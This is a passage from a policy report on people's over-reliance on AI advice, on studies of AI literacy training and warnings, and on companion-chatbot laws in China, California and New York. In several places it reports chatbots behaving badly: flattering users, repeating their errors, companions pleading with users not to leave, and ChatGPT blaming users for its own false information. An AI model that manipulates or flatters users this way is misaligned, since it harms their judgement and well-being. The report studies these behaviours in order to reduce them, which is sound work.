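| Took the AI's answer when only the AI was right | 68% before, 45% after | 24% before, 36% after |
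| Kept their own answer when only they were right | 72% before, 30% after | 29% before, 52% after |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 47% before, 48% after | 31% before, 36% after |

The people who had overrated themselves seemed to improve, but none of their gains met the threshold for statistical significance, which the researchers had tightened because they were testing several hypotheses. The people who had underrated themselves got clearly worse. They turned down more good advice and accepted more bad advice, so they switched as often as before. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made these people overconfident or put them off the AI, but either change should have made them switch less often.

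Much of the pattern may be regression to the mean. Someone who guesses well on six problems will often score higher than she expected, which puts her in the group who underestimated themselves, but she probably won't be as lucky on the next six. Bad luck has the opposite effect. One group's scores would therefore fall and the other's rise even if the tutorial did nothing. A comparison with people who had no tutorial is more reliable, and it showed no significant effect on accuracy.

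The evidence that the tutorial taught people to judge their own scores has a similar weakness. Their average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but the researchers had left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, and those people could only have got worse.

### Lessons in how chatbots fail

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One took about four minutes to read and explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The other was a brief general introduction. The students then tried eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

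Students who had read the lesson accepted 49 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56 per cent in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 37 per cent of the right ones, compared with 19 per cent in the control group. Overall, they responded correctly to 57 per cent of the recommendations, and the control group to 62.5 per cent.

The trial had too few students to reliably detect a fall in over-reliance smaller than about 28 percentage points. The rise in under-reliance is also hard to interpret. When students declined a recommendation, the researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the options. A student who wanted to solve the puzzle herself, and would have reached the same correct answer, was therefore counted as rejecting good advice. Some of the rise may have come from students being more willing to check ChatGPT's answers, which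 the lesson was meant to teach.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with better results. In one from 2021, a short text about a model's weakness on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In the other, from 2023, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust the simulated AI systems in such experiments differently from how they trust ChatGPT.

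A longer lesson with practical exercises had clearer effects on behaviour. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned why chatbots make mistakes, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, checking the reply and asking again. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out important information.

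Pupils from the workshop accepted 52 per cent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67 per cent in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent. Their final answers were slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

Which classes attended the workshop depended on school timetables, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were less committed than the rest, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. The pupils also had the chatbot throughout, so the scores don't show whether they learned more science.

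Training users can also improve the advice they get from AI. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people to rank items for a survival problem, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, because the assistant tended to repeat their reasoning. After people received training in how to write prompts, the assistant copied fewer of their mistakes, though it still copied some.

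### Warnings and feedback

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three measures against over-reliance on a language model's advice: adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain passages, and giving the answer only implicitly. In the experiment, 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admissions test and estimated quantities from images, first alone and then again after seeing the advice. The measures reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

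A general disclaimer may not help, as the hundred cases show. The fallible user accepted the AI's answer in 12 cases where only the AI was right and 5 where only she was right. If a warning made her reject a quarter of these answers at random, she would lose three correct answers and gain about one. She would over-rely on the AI less, but her score would fall from 77 to about 75.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) also concludes that disclaimers don't work, even for technically literate people. But it relies on ratings from 52 respondents, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had read the disclaimer.

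A warning about a particular answer can help more than a general one, because people then know which answer to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had training in AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

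The trial did not test the two cues separately, but only the traffic light could show doctors which cases to check. The light also gave them another automated signal to rely on, and it would be green if all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

People can learn to judge a model if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the correct answers came to follow reliable models more than unreliable ones. Those who didn't see the answers showed no significant sign of learning which models to trust. Even in their last trials, a model changed their minds 89 per cent of the time if they had been unsure, and 44 per cent if they had been confident.

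This may be the most useful finding for teachers, because everyday use of chatbots provides so little feedback. A programmer finds out quickly if a chatbot's code doesn't run, but someone who asks whether to forgive her sister may never learn whether the advice was good. A course could provide feedback by using problems whose answers the teacher knows, although it is unclear how much of what students learn would carry over to personal decisions.

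### Knowing more or feeling surer

Some evidence suggests that people who know more about AI are better at judging when to rely on it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people with higher chatbot literacy were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, and people who trusted it more were less often right. Puppart and Aru cite a study in which clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment the AI recommended as those who said they were extremely familiar with it. These findings are correlations, and people who know more about AI may also be better at the task or more inclined to check things.

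Other studies found no such link. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that self-reported AI literacy did not predict how computer science students relied on AI. In the French workshop study, pupils' opinions of their own understanding predicted neither their behaviour nor their scores.

Lessons can also make people feel more knowledgeable without improving their decisions. The Estonian students who read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they were no better at using its advice. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did, but they didn't rate their ability to recognise persuasion by AI any higher. A school that judges its course by asking pupils how much they learned could easily conclude that it worked when it didn't.

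### Training and drills at work

AI errors can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of AI literacy training, including practice in evaluating AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 such doctors in Pakistan. Half could consult ChatGPT's normal recommendations for six cases. The other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. If the whole difference came from those three cases, their scores on them were about 28 points lower.

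All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. To find out, researchers could repeat the trial with a random half of the doctors taking the course only after it ends.

One reason to expect only modest benefits from user education is that AI errors can look plausible. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes tests in which researchers put one false detail into each of 300 medical cases. On average, six language models built on the false detail in 66 per cent of their answers. Better prompts, which a course could teach, cut this to 44 per cent, but a doctor would still have to notice the remaining errors.

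Employers can also run "reliance drills", in which they give staff AI advice that contains mistakes and see whether they catch them, much as companies send fake phishing emails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, mentions these drills as a way to monitor over-reliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), which proposed them, warned that they could create new safety risks, harm users' mental health or lead people to rely on AI too little.

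The last risk depends partly on scoring. If a hospital counts only the planted errors that a doctor catches, a doctor who rejects everything gets a perfect score, so the hospital also needs to count how often she rejects sound advice. A single drill is also weak evidence about one person. If she catches 6 of 10 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 26 to 88 per cent. Drills are better suited to finding weak spots in a department than to judging its members, and staff who know this may find them less stressful.

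The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that the usefulness of such measures varies with the task, the users and the setting. It adds that people often delegate work to AI for convenience, so making them work without AI can remove some of the benefit. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested different forms of AI support and similarly concludes that none is likely to work everywhere. The same caution applies to the trials of teaching, which differ in almost every respect, including the pupils' ages and the definition of a mistake.

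### Reminders that a chatbot is not a person

A student who copies wrong answers may not know how often chatbots make mistakes, but the grieving man knows that his companion is a chatbot. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online posts, found that users gave their conversations emotional significance even though they knew they were talking to a chatbot.

A reminder could still help the minority of users who have come to believe that a chatbot is conscious, particularly if the chatbot has told them so. It could also cover facts users may not have considered, such as that the company can alter or withdraw the companion, or that nobody will come to check on them if they stop replying. Another use would be to interrupt a long evening session with a suggestion to call a particular friend. The statement "I am not a person" serves only the first of these purposes,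 and not very well.

No published controlled trial appears to have tested such reminders on emotionally attached users. The nearest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues' experiment on quarrels, in which telling people that AI had written a reply lowered their trust in it but did not weaken the effect of its flattery. That experiment measured people's judgement after one reply, so it is only a rough guide to how a reminder would affect an attachment that has lasted a year.

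Some US states now require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine, on the theory that this will make users less attached. Linnea Laestadius, who led the study of Replika users' posts, and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point out that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding makes people feel closer, so reminders could make them more attached.

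They also argue that reminders could hurt lonely users, who may feel even more alone when told that their one source of support isn't human. They fear that, at worst, reminding suicidal users that the companion is unreachable in this world could encourage them to think about ending their lives.

A message could be too familiar to help and still be painful to read. A widow, for example, knows that her husband is dead, and would not want her phone to tell her so every few hours. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The two researchers accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts and less harmful in less emotional conversations. They want studies of how reminders affect dependence and, according to Michigan State University (2026), of how best to word them.

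Break prompts interrupt people without addressing what the chatbot is. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists several designs, including a message after 20 minutes asking whether to leave or continue, and a screen that gradually fades during prolonged unintended use. Whether such prompts help attached users of companion chatbots also seems untested. They might help someone who has lost track of time, but probably not someone who has nobody else to talk to. They would also achieve little if the companion then pleaded with the user to stay, as some did in De Freitas and colleagues' audit.

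Researchers could test both kinds of message in one trial by randomly assigning willing users of a companion app to receive no message, a reminder that the app isn't a person, or a suggestion to contact someone they had named in advance. After a month, they could compare the groups' loneliness, sleep and contact with friends, looking separately at users who were lonely at the start. They would need to watch for distress throughout and stop any message that caused it.

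### Who should bear the burden

In *The Illusion of Friendship*, Islam (2026) calls education "a foundational defence" against emotional over-reliance. Islam explains to general readers how a language model breaks text into pieces and predicts the next one, in the hope that understanding this will loosen their attachment. Islam also proposes human accountability and designs with fewer humanlike cues.

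User education can protect people from products whose makers ignore safety, and help those who use AI too little. But there is little support for the hope that technical knowledge will end an emotional bond. For example, the woman who believed a chatbot could put her in touch with her dead brother had worked on language models.

Critics object that education moves the burden from companies to users. Millions of users would each have to learn to resist flattery that a company could reduce for everyone at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Those in a crisis are the least able to apply what they learned. A company that has warned its users may also find it easier to blame them when something goes wrong. Something similar happened on a smaller scale to some Reddit users in Noshin and Sultana's study, when ChatGPT gave them false information and then told them they had misunderstood it.

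The parties involved include firms that buy or license models, as well as developers and users. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the views of 272 experts, one of whom commented that these firms "can and will ignore even effective mitigations". Another thought that most of the danger came from unsafe use by people who don't understand AI's limits.

A fair division of responsibility would follow what each party knows and can change. Companies can measure how often a model fails on a type of question and how long someone has been talking to it, and they control how much it flatters users. Employers decide whether staff have time to check its answers. Users know how much depends on an answer and whether they have a friend they could call. Education can help them act on that knowledge, but it can't teach them which of a chatbot's confident answers are wrong.

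## Laws on companion chatbots and AI use, and what is known of their effects

A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users to a competitor that doesn't. A law can reduce that risk by binding both companies. It can also govern things that a filter doesn't cover, such as the company's goals, the notifications its app sends, the age of its users and who pays when a user is harmed. China, California and New York have adopted detailed rules of this kind since 2025.

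### China's interim measures

Five Chinese government bodies issued the country's first rules for companion chatbots in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

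City-Yuwa Partners' *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a complete Japanese translation of the interim measures on anthropomorphic AI services. Article 10 forbids companies to make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Article 8 forbids catering to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. Article 8 seems to be breached only if a company does all three. If so, a regulator would have to show that users' relationships had suffered, which is hard even for researchers who follow hundreds of people for a year.

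Article 18 requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI, and to remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The 13-year-old girl who talked to a chatbot for five hours at night would have received two reminders, but someone who talks to one for an hour every evening would receive none. If a company detects signs of excessive dependence, it must also show a prominent message, such as a pop-up, saying that AI wrote the replies. It is unknown whether such messages help users who are attached to a chatbot.

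The crisis rules require more than a helpline number. If a user is clearly about to attempt suicide, the company must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Companies must also let users leave easily and may not prolong the conversation once they ask to go. This exit rule would prohibit the pleas and hints found in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, and it is one of the better-supported provisions because of their experiment on farewells.

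The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. That is negligible for a company the size of ByteDance, but regulators can also order a company to stop the service. The measures also have political aims. They ban content that violates "socialist core values", so companies must censor their chatbots as well as make them safer.

### California's two laws

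California's first companion chatbot law became final on 13 October 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 243*, 2025). It required companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a plan for users who mention suicide or self-harm (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). If a company knew that a user was a minor, it also had to suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. A company that never asked about age could avoid these extra duties.

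The second law, SB 1119, largely removes that loophole. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The law applies to any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs across several conversations, so Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

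The law sets defaults for children that only a parent can change (text published by CalMatters, 2026). The chatbot may not send push notifications or, with some exceptions, use earlier conversations in later ones. A child can use it for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have feelings, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering them out of proportion to the context.

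Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and act to reduce them. OpenAI might have tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o for sycophancy if it had been under a similar duty. Independent auditors must check compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. Their reports must describe how companies tested whether their safeguards work, which could eventually provide evidence that is now missing.

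However, the law has gaps. Its definition of psychological harm covers only severe and foreseeable harm to "a reasonable child", which would exclude a slight rise in loneliness across millions of users. Until 2032, the audits are optional for companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which probably exempts many specialist companion apps. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.

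Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company $50 million. Children and their parents can also sue for actual harm, although emotional harm must amount to serious distress. They would still have to show that the violation caused the harm, a question that the settlement in *Garcia* left open.

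### New York's twelve barred features

New York already had a rule for users of all ages. According to the New York State Senate, a provision in the 2025 state budget requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. The chatbots must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at least once a day and in conversations of more than three hours.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for minors, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve features that companies may not offer to anyone under 18. Seven concern simulated relationships. The chatbot may not:

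- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- present replies as personal opinions or emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- use personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before
- mislead minors about being a machine without feelings.

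The eighth category lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The remaining four cover encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or drug use; encouraging secrecy or isolation; putting engagement ahead of safety; and sexual material.

The ban on using earlier information could make some children less safe. Read literally, it forbids tools such as OpenAI's safety summaries for minors, because a mention of suicidal thoughts is information about the user's mental health. California's law avoids the problem by exempting information that is necessary for a child's safety. New York's attorney general can issue regulations, and should make clear whether companies may use such information there.

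The law covers nearly any generative AI system that holds a conversation, with exceptions for tools such as customer service bots that can't respond on other topics. Courts can impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the total could depend heavily on whether a court counts violations by child, conversation or message.

### The three sets of rules compared

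| | China | California (SB 1119) | New York (S9051B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 15 July 2026 | Mostly from 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Services covered | Those offering continuing emotional interaction | Chatbots able to meet social needs | Nearly all conversational generative AI |
| Users protected | All ages, with extra rules for minors and older people | Minors, or everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | Minors, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked |
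| Flattery | Banned if it is excessive, induces dependence and damages relationships | Companies must try to prevent excessive flattery of minors | Banned for minors |
| Simulated bonds | No virtual partners or relatives for minors | Companies must try to prevent claims of feelings, romance or a special relationship | No claims of feelings or a relationship |
| Who enforces the rules | The Cyberspace Administration and other government bodies | Public prosecutors, and children or parents who sue | The attorney general |
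| Largest fine or civil penalty | 200,000 yuan | $15,000 per affected child for each violation | $25,000 per violation |

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) compared a draft of China's measures with the earlier New York and California laws. Xin argued that American law treats artificial intimacy as the user's choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China also tries to protect users' relationships. The newer American laws have narrowed that difference for children, but it remains large for adults.

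The evidence on emotional bonds comes mostly from adults, while the American laws mainly protect children. Experiments with adults support limits on flattery and simulated emotion more strongly than limits on memory. Children may react more strongly than adults to all three, and lawmakers may reasonably protect them without waiting for proof. But nobody yet knows whether a limit of two hours a day is better for a 15-year-old than a limit of one or four.

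### Over-reliance at work and in school

These laws mostly concern trust in a chatbot's goodwill. The European Union's AI Act also addresses over-reliance on a system's answers. As adopted in 2024, it requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to help the people who oversee those systems stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires companies that supply or use AI to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have enough AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and replacing the literacy duty with encouragement from governments, so both provisions may have changed since.

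The trial with trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. A law that required suppliers to show how often overseers catch planted errors, and how often they wrongly reject correct output, would be harder to satisfy with a training presentation alone. The literacy duty covers only staff and others who operate AI for a company, so it doesn't apply to a student who copies a chatbot's answers at home.

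In September 2026, the school districts of New York City and Los Angeles announced bans on students' use of generative AI. Education Week reported that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students.

The experiments on over-reliance give these bans some support, but the harm seemed to depend on how people used AI. A complete ban removes AI tutors that support students' own attempts as well as chatbots that give away answers. It may also have little effect on homework, which many students do on devices the school doesn't control.

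Researchers could test whether New York's ban helps by comparing how scores on tests taken without AI change among pupils in the last year of middle school, who are under the ban, and those in the first year of high school, who are not. If the ban helps, the younger group's scores should rise more than they did in earlier years.

None of these laws directly addresses people who avoid AI that would help them. China's measures come closest, by promoting AI literacy and encouraging services that keep older people company, but a patient could understand AI well and still reject its advice. Governments shouldn't force her to accept it, because she has a right to refuse treatment for any reason, but they can give cautious people better grounds for trust. California's law, for example, bars companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children unless the chatbots are regulated medical devices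 designed for that purpose. Such a rule could help parents tell a tested medical tool from a companion that only sounds like a doctor, though it wouldn't persuade people who refuse any computer's advice.

### The withdrawal of companions in China

The clearest effect of any of these laws so far is that users in China lost AI companions. China's measures allow adults to have AI partners, but several of the country's biggest chatbots stopped offering them. Tencent removed custom characters from Yuanbao in June. On 3 July, ByteDance's Doubao announced that its characters would go offline on the 15th, and a day later Alibaba's Qwen said that it would disable user-created characters on the 10th (*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, 2026). The suspended features included romantic companions and recreations of dead people (Yang, 2026, *New rules to reduce emotional dependency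 on AI*).

Liu, Ren and Chen (2026) report in *你的聊天“搭子”即将下线，AI情感陪伴产品断连倒计时*, an Economic Observer article, that some users had spent a year or two shaping a companion and had less than half a month to say goodbye. The measures require companies to announce a shutdown in advance when they can, but set no minimum notice period. Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that Doubao let users export their conversations until 15 October, while Qwen's users were to lose access to theirs. Exported conversations could help someone rebuild a companion elsewhere.

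*China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026) describes a woman from Tianjin who wrote a memorial to her "AI husband" of two years. She knew that he wasn't real, but wrote that "a string of code has given me the greatest emotional support". *China Bans AI Companion Bots, Millions Bid Farewell to Virtual Partners* (Curl, 2026) reports that another user could not accept that an "AI lover" would leave forever. In September, seven weeks after the rules took effect, some users told Sixth Tone that they felt an "emotional void" (*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026). Their distress had lasted longer than the 30 days that De Freitas and colleagues studied after earlier app changes.

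These users chose to speak about their grief, so their accounts can't show how common it was. On the social network Weibo, some people objected to the loss of long-term companions, while others saw a sensible business decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, reports that some users suspected the government of trying to raise the birth rate.

The companies' decisions may have had more than one cause. Doubao told users only that it was adjusting its product, and an industry observer quoted by Ma and Zhang thought low commercial value might have contributed. The timing makes the new rules the most likely trigger. Removing the feature was simpler than having to detect dependence, handle emergencies and risk an order to close the service, all under a vaguely worded ban. If lawmakers want companies to make companions safer instead of withdrawing them,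 they need to state clearly what makes a companion safe.

Former users could still end up better off, as participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial did after a two-week break from AI. But most participants had used AI mainly for work, and a woman who has lost her main source of comfort may have nobody to turn to. *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026) argues that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek such comfort, as well as restricting the technology.

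It is too late to measure how these users felt before the announcement. Researchers could still ask willing users for phone and messaging records from the months before and after the shutdown, and check whether these users contacted friends more often than similar people who never had a companion chatbot.

There is even less evidence about the effects of American laws. New York's new law and most of SB 1119 have yet to take effect, and nobody appears to have published a study of whether SB 243 changed users' well-being. States can also act under older laws. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

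### Age checks and privacy

To protect children, companies have to find out which users are children, so adults may have to prove their age too. Suppose an app has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its age check misclassifies 5 per cent of each group. It would treat 45,000 adults as children and 5,000 children as adults. Some of those adults would then have to give an identity document to a company that already holds their private conversations.

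Both states try to protect users' privacy. In California, phones and app stores will pass on an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, so apps don't need to see an identity document. This works less well in a web browser, where companies may have to use methods such as analysing a user's face. New York requires companies to delete age data immediately after the check, with narrow exceptions, and to offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company.

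A company can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the child version, but then adults lose features they may want. Every available option disadvantages someone, and the risk of harm to children is a good reason to accept a modest inconvenience to adults. That argument is weaker for features with little evidence of harm, such as memory.

### Flattery and other vague terms

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, says New York's categories are broad and partly undefined. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports her concern that it's unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. "Well done" might be flattery or fair praise for a child who has solved a hard problem. Asking how a child is feeling might be manipulative, or it might be what a good teacher would do. Even clinicians often disagreed about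 which of ChatGPT's replies were desirable, and judges are unlikely to agree more often.

Supporters respond that delay is also harmful. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, cited the death of Adam Raine. He said lawmakers could no longer tell parents they weren't taking their children's safety seriously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The urgency is understandable, but it doesn't help a company decide which of its chatbot's replies to change.

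The attorney general could make the ban on flattery workable by defining it through tests. A regulator could set a maximum score on a test like the one Cheng and colleagues built from Reddit disputes, and keep the questions secret. Companies would then know roughly what the rule required, and a single kind remark from a chatbot would not put them in breach. The attorney general's office should know what the drafters intended, since it helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

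### Adults' freedom and lost support

One objection to China's rules is that they restrict what adults may use, when many adults can judge for themselves whether an AI partner is good for them. This objection is strongest against rules that remove a service altogether and much weaker against rules on manipulation, because banning a chatbot from pleading with users who want to leave doesn't take away anything they chose.

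Age is also a crude guide to who needs protection. Dong and Wang (2026), who submitted their article before China published the final measures, criticise the rules for using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups and want them to consider mental state as well. The surveys support this, since distress and a lack of supportive relationships are better warning signs than age. But companies would then have to assess users' mental health, which would produce many false alarms because they would be looking for something rare.

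Rules can also take away helpful support. Yang describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who asks her smart speaker and phone about the weather, her plants and her blood pressure medication. She values an assistant that doesn't get impatient when she repeats a question, and says it makes her feel more at ease. Her speaker probably falls outside China's measures because it mainly answers questions, but a company worried about being covered might make it less warm than the law allows.

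The Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, made a similar objection in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that an earlier version of the bill would effectively ban minors from useful educational and research tools. That seems exaggerated for the final law, since a chatbot can explain fractions without flattering a child or claiming to be a friend. But a company may decide that removing twelve features would cost more than it earns from young users, and exclude them. A lonely teenager might then move to an app with fewer safeguards based abroad, where New York's attorney general would find it harder to enforce the law.
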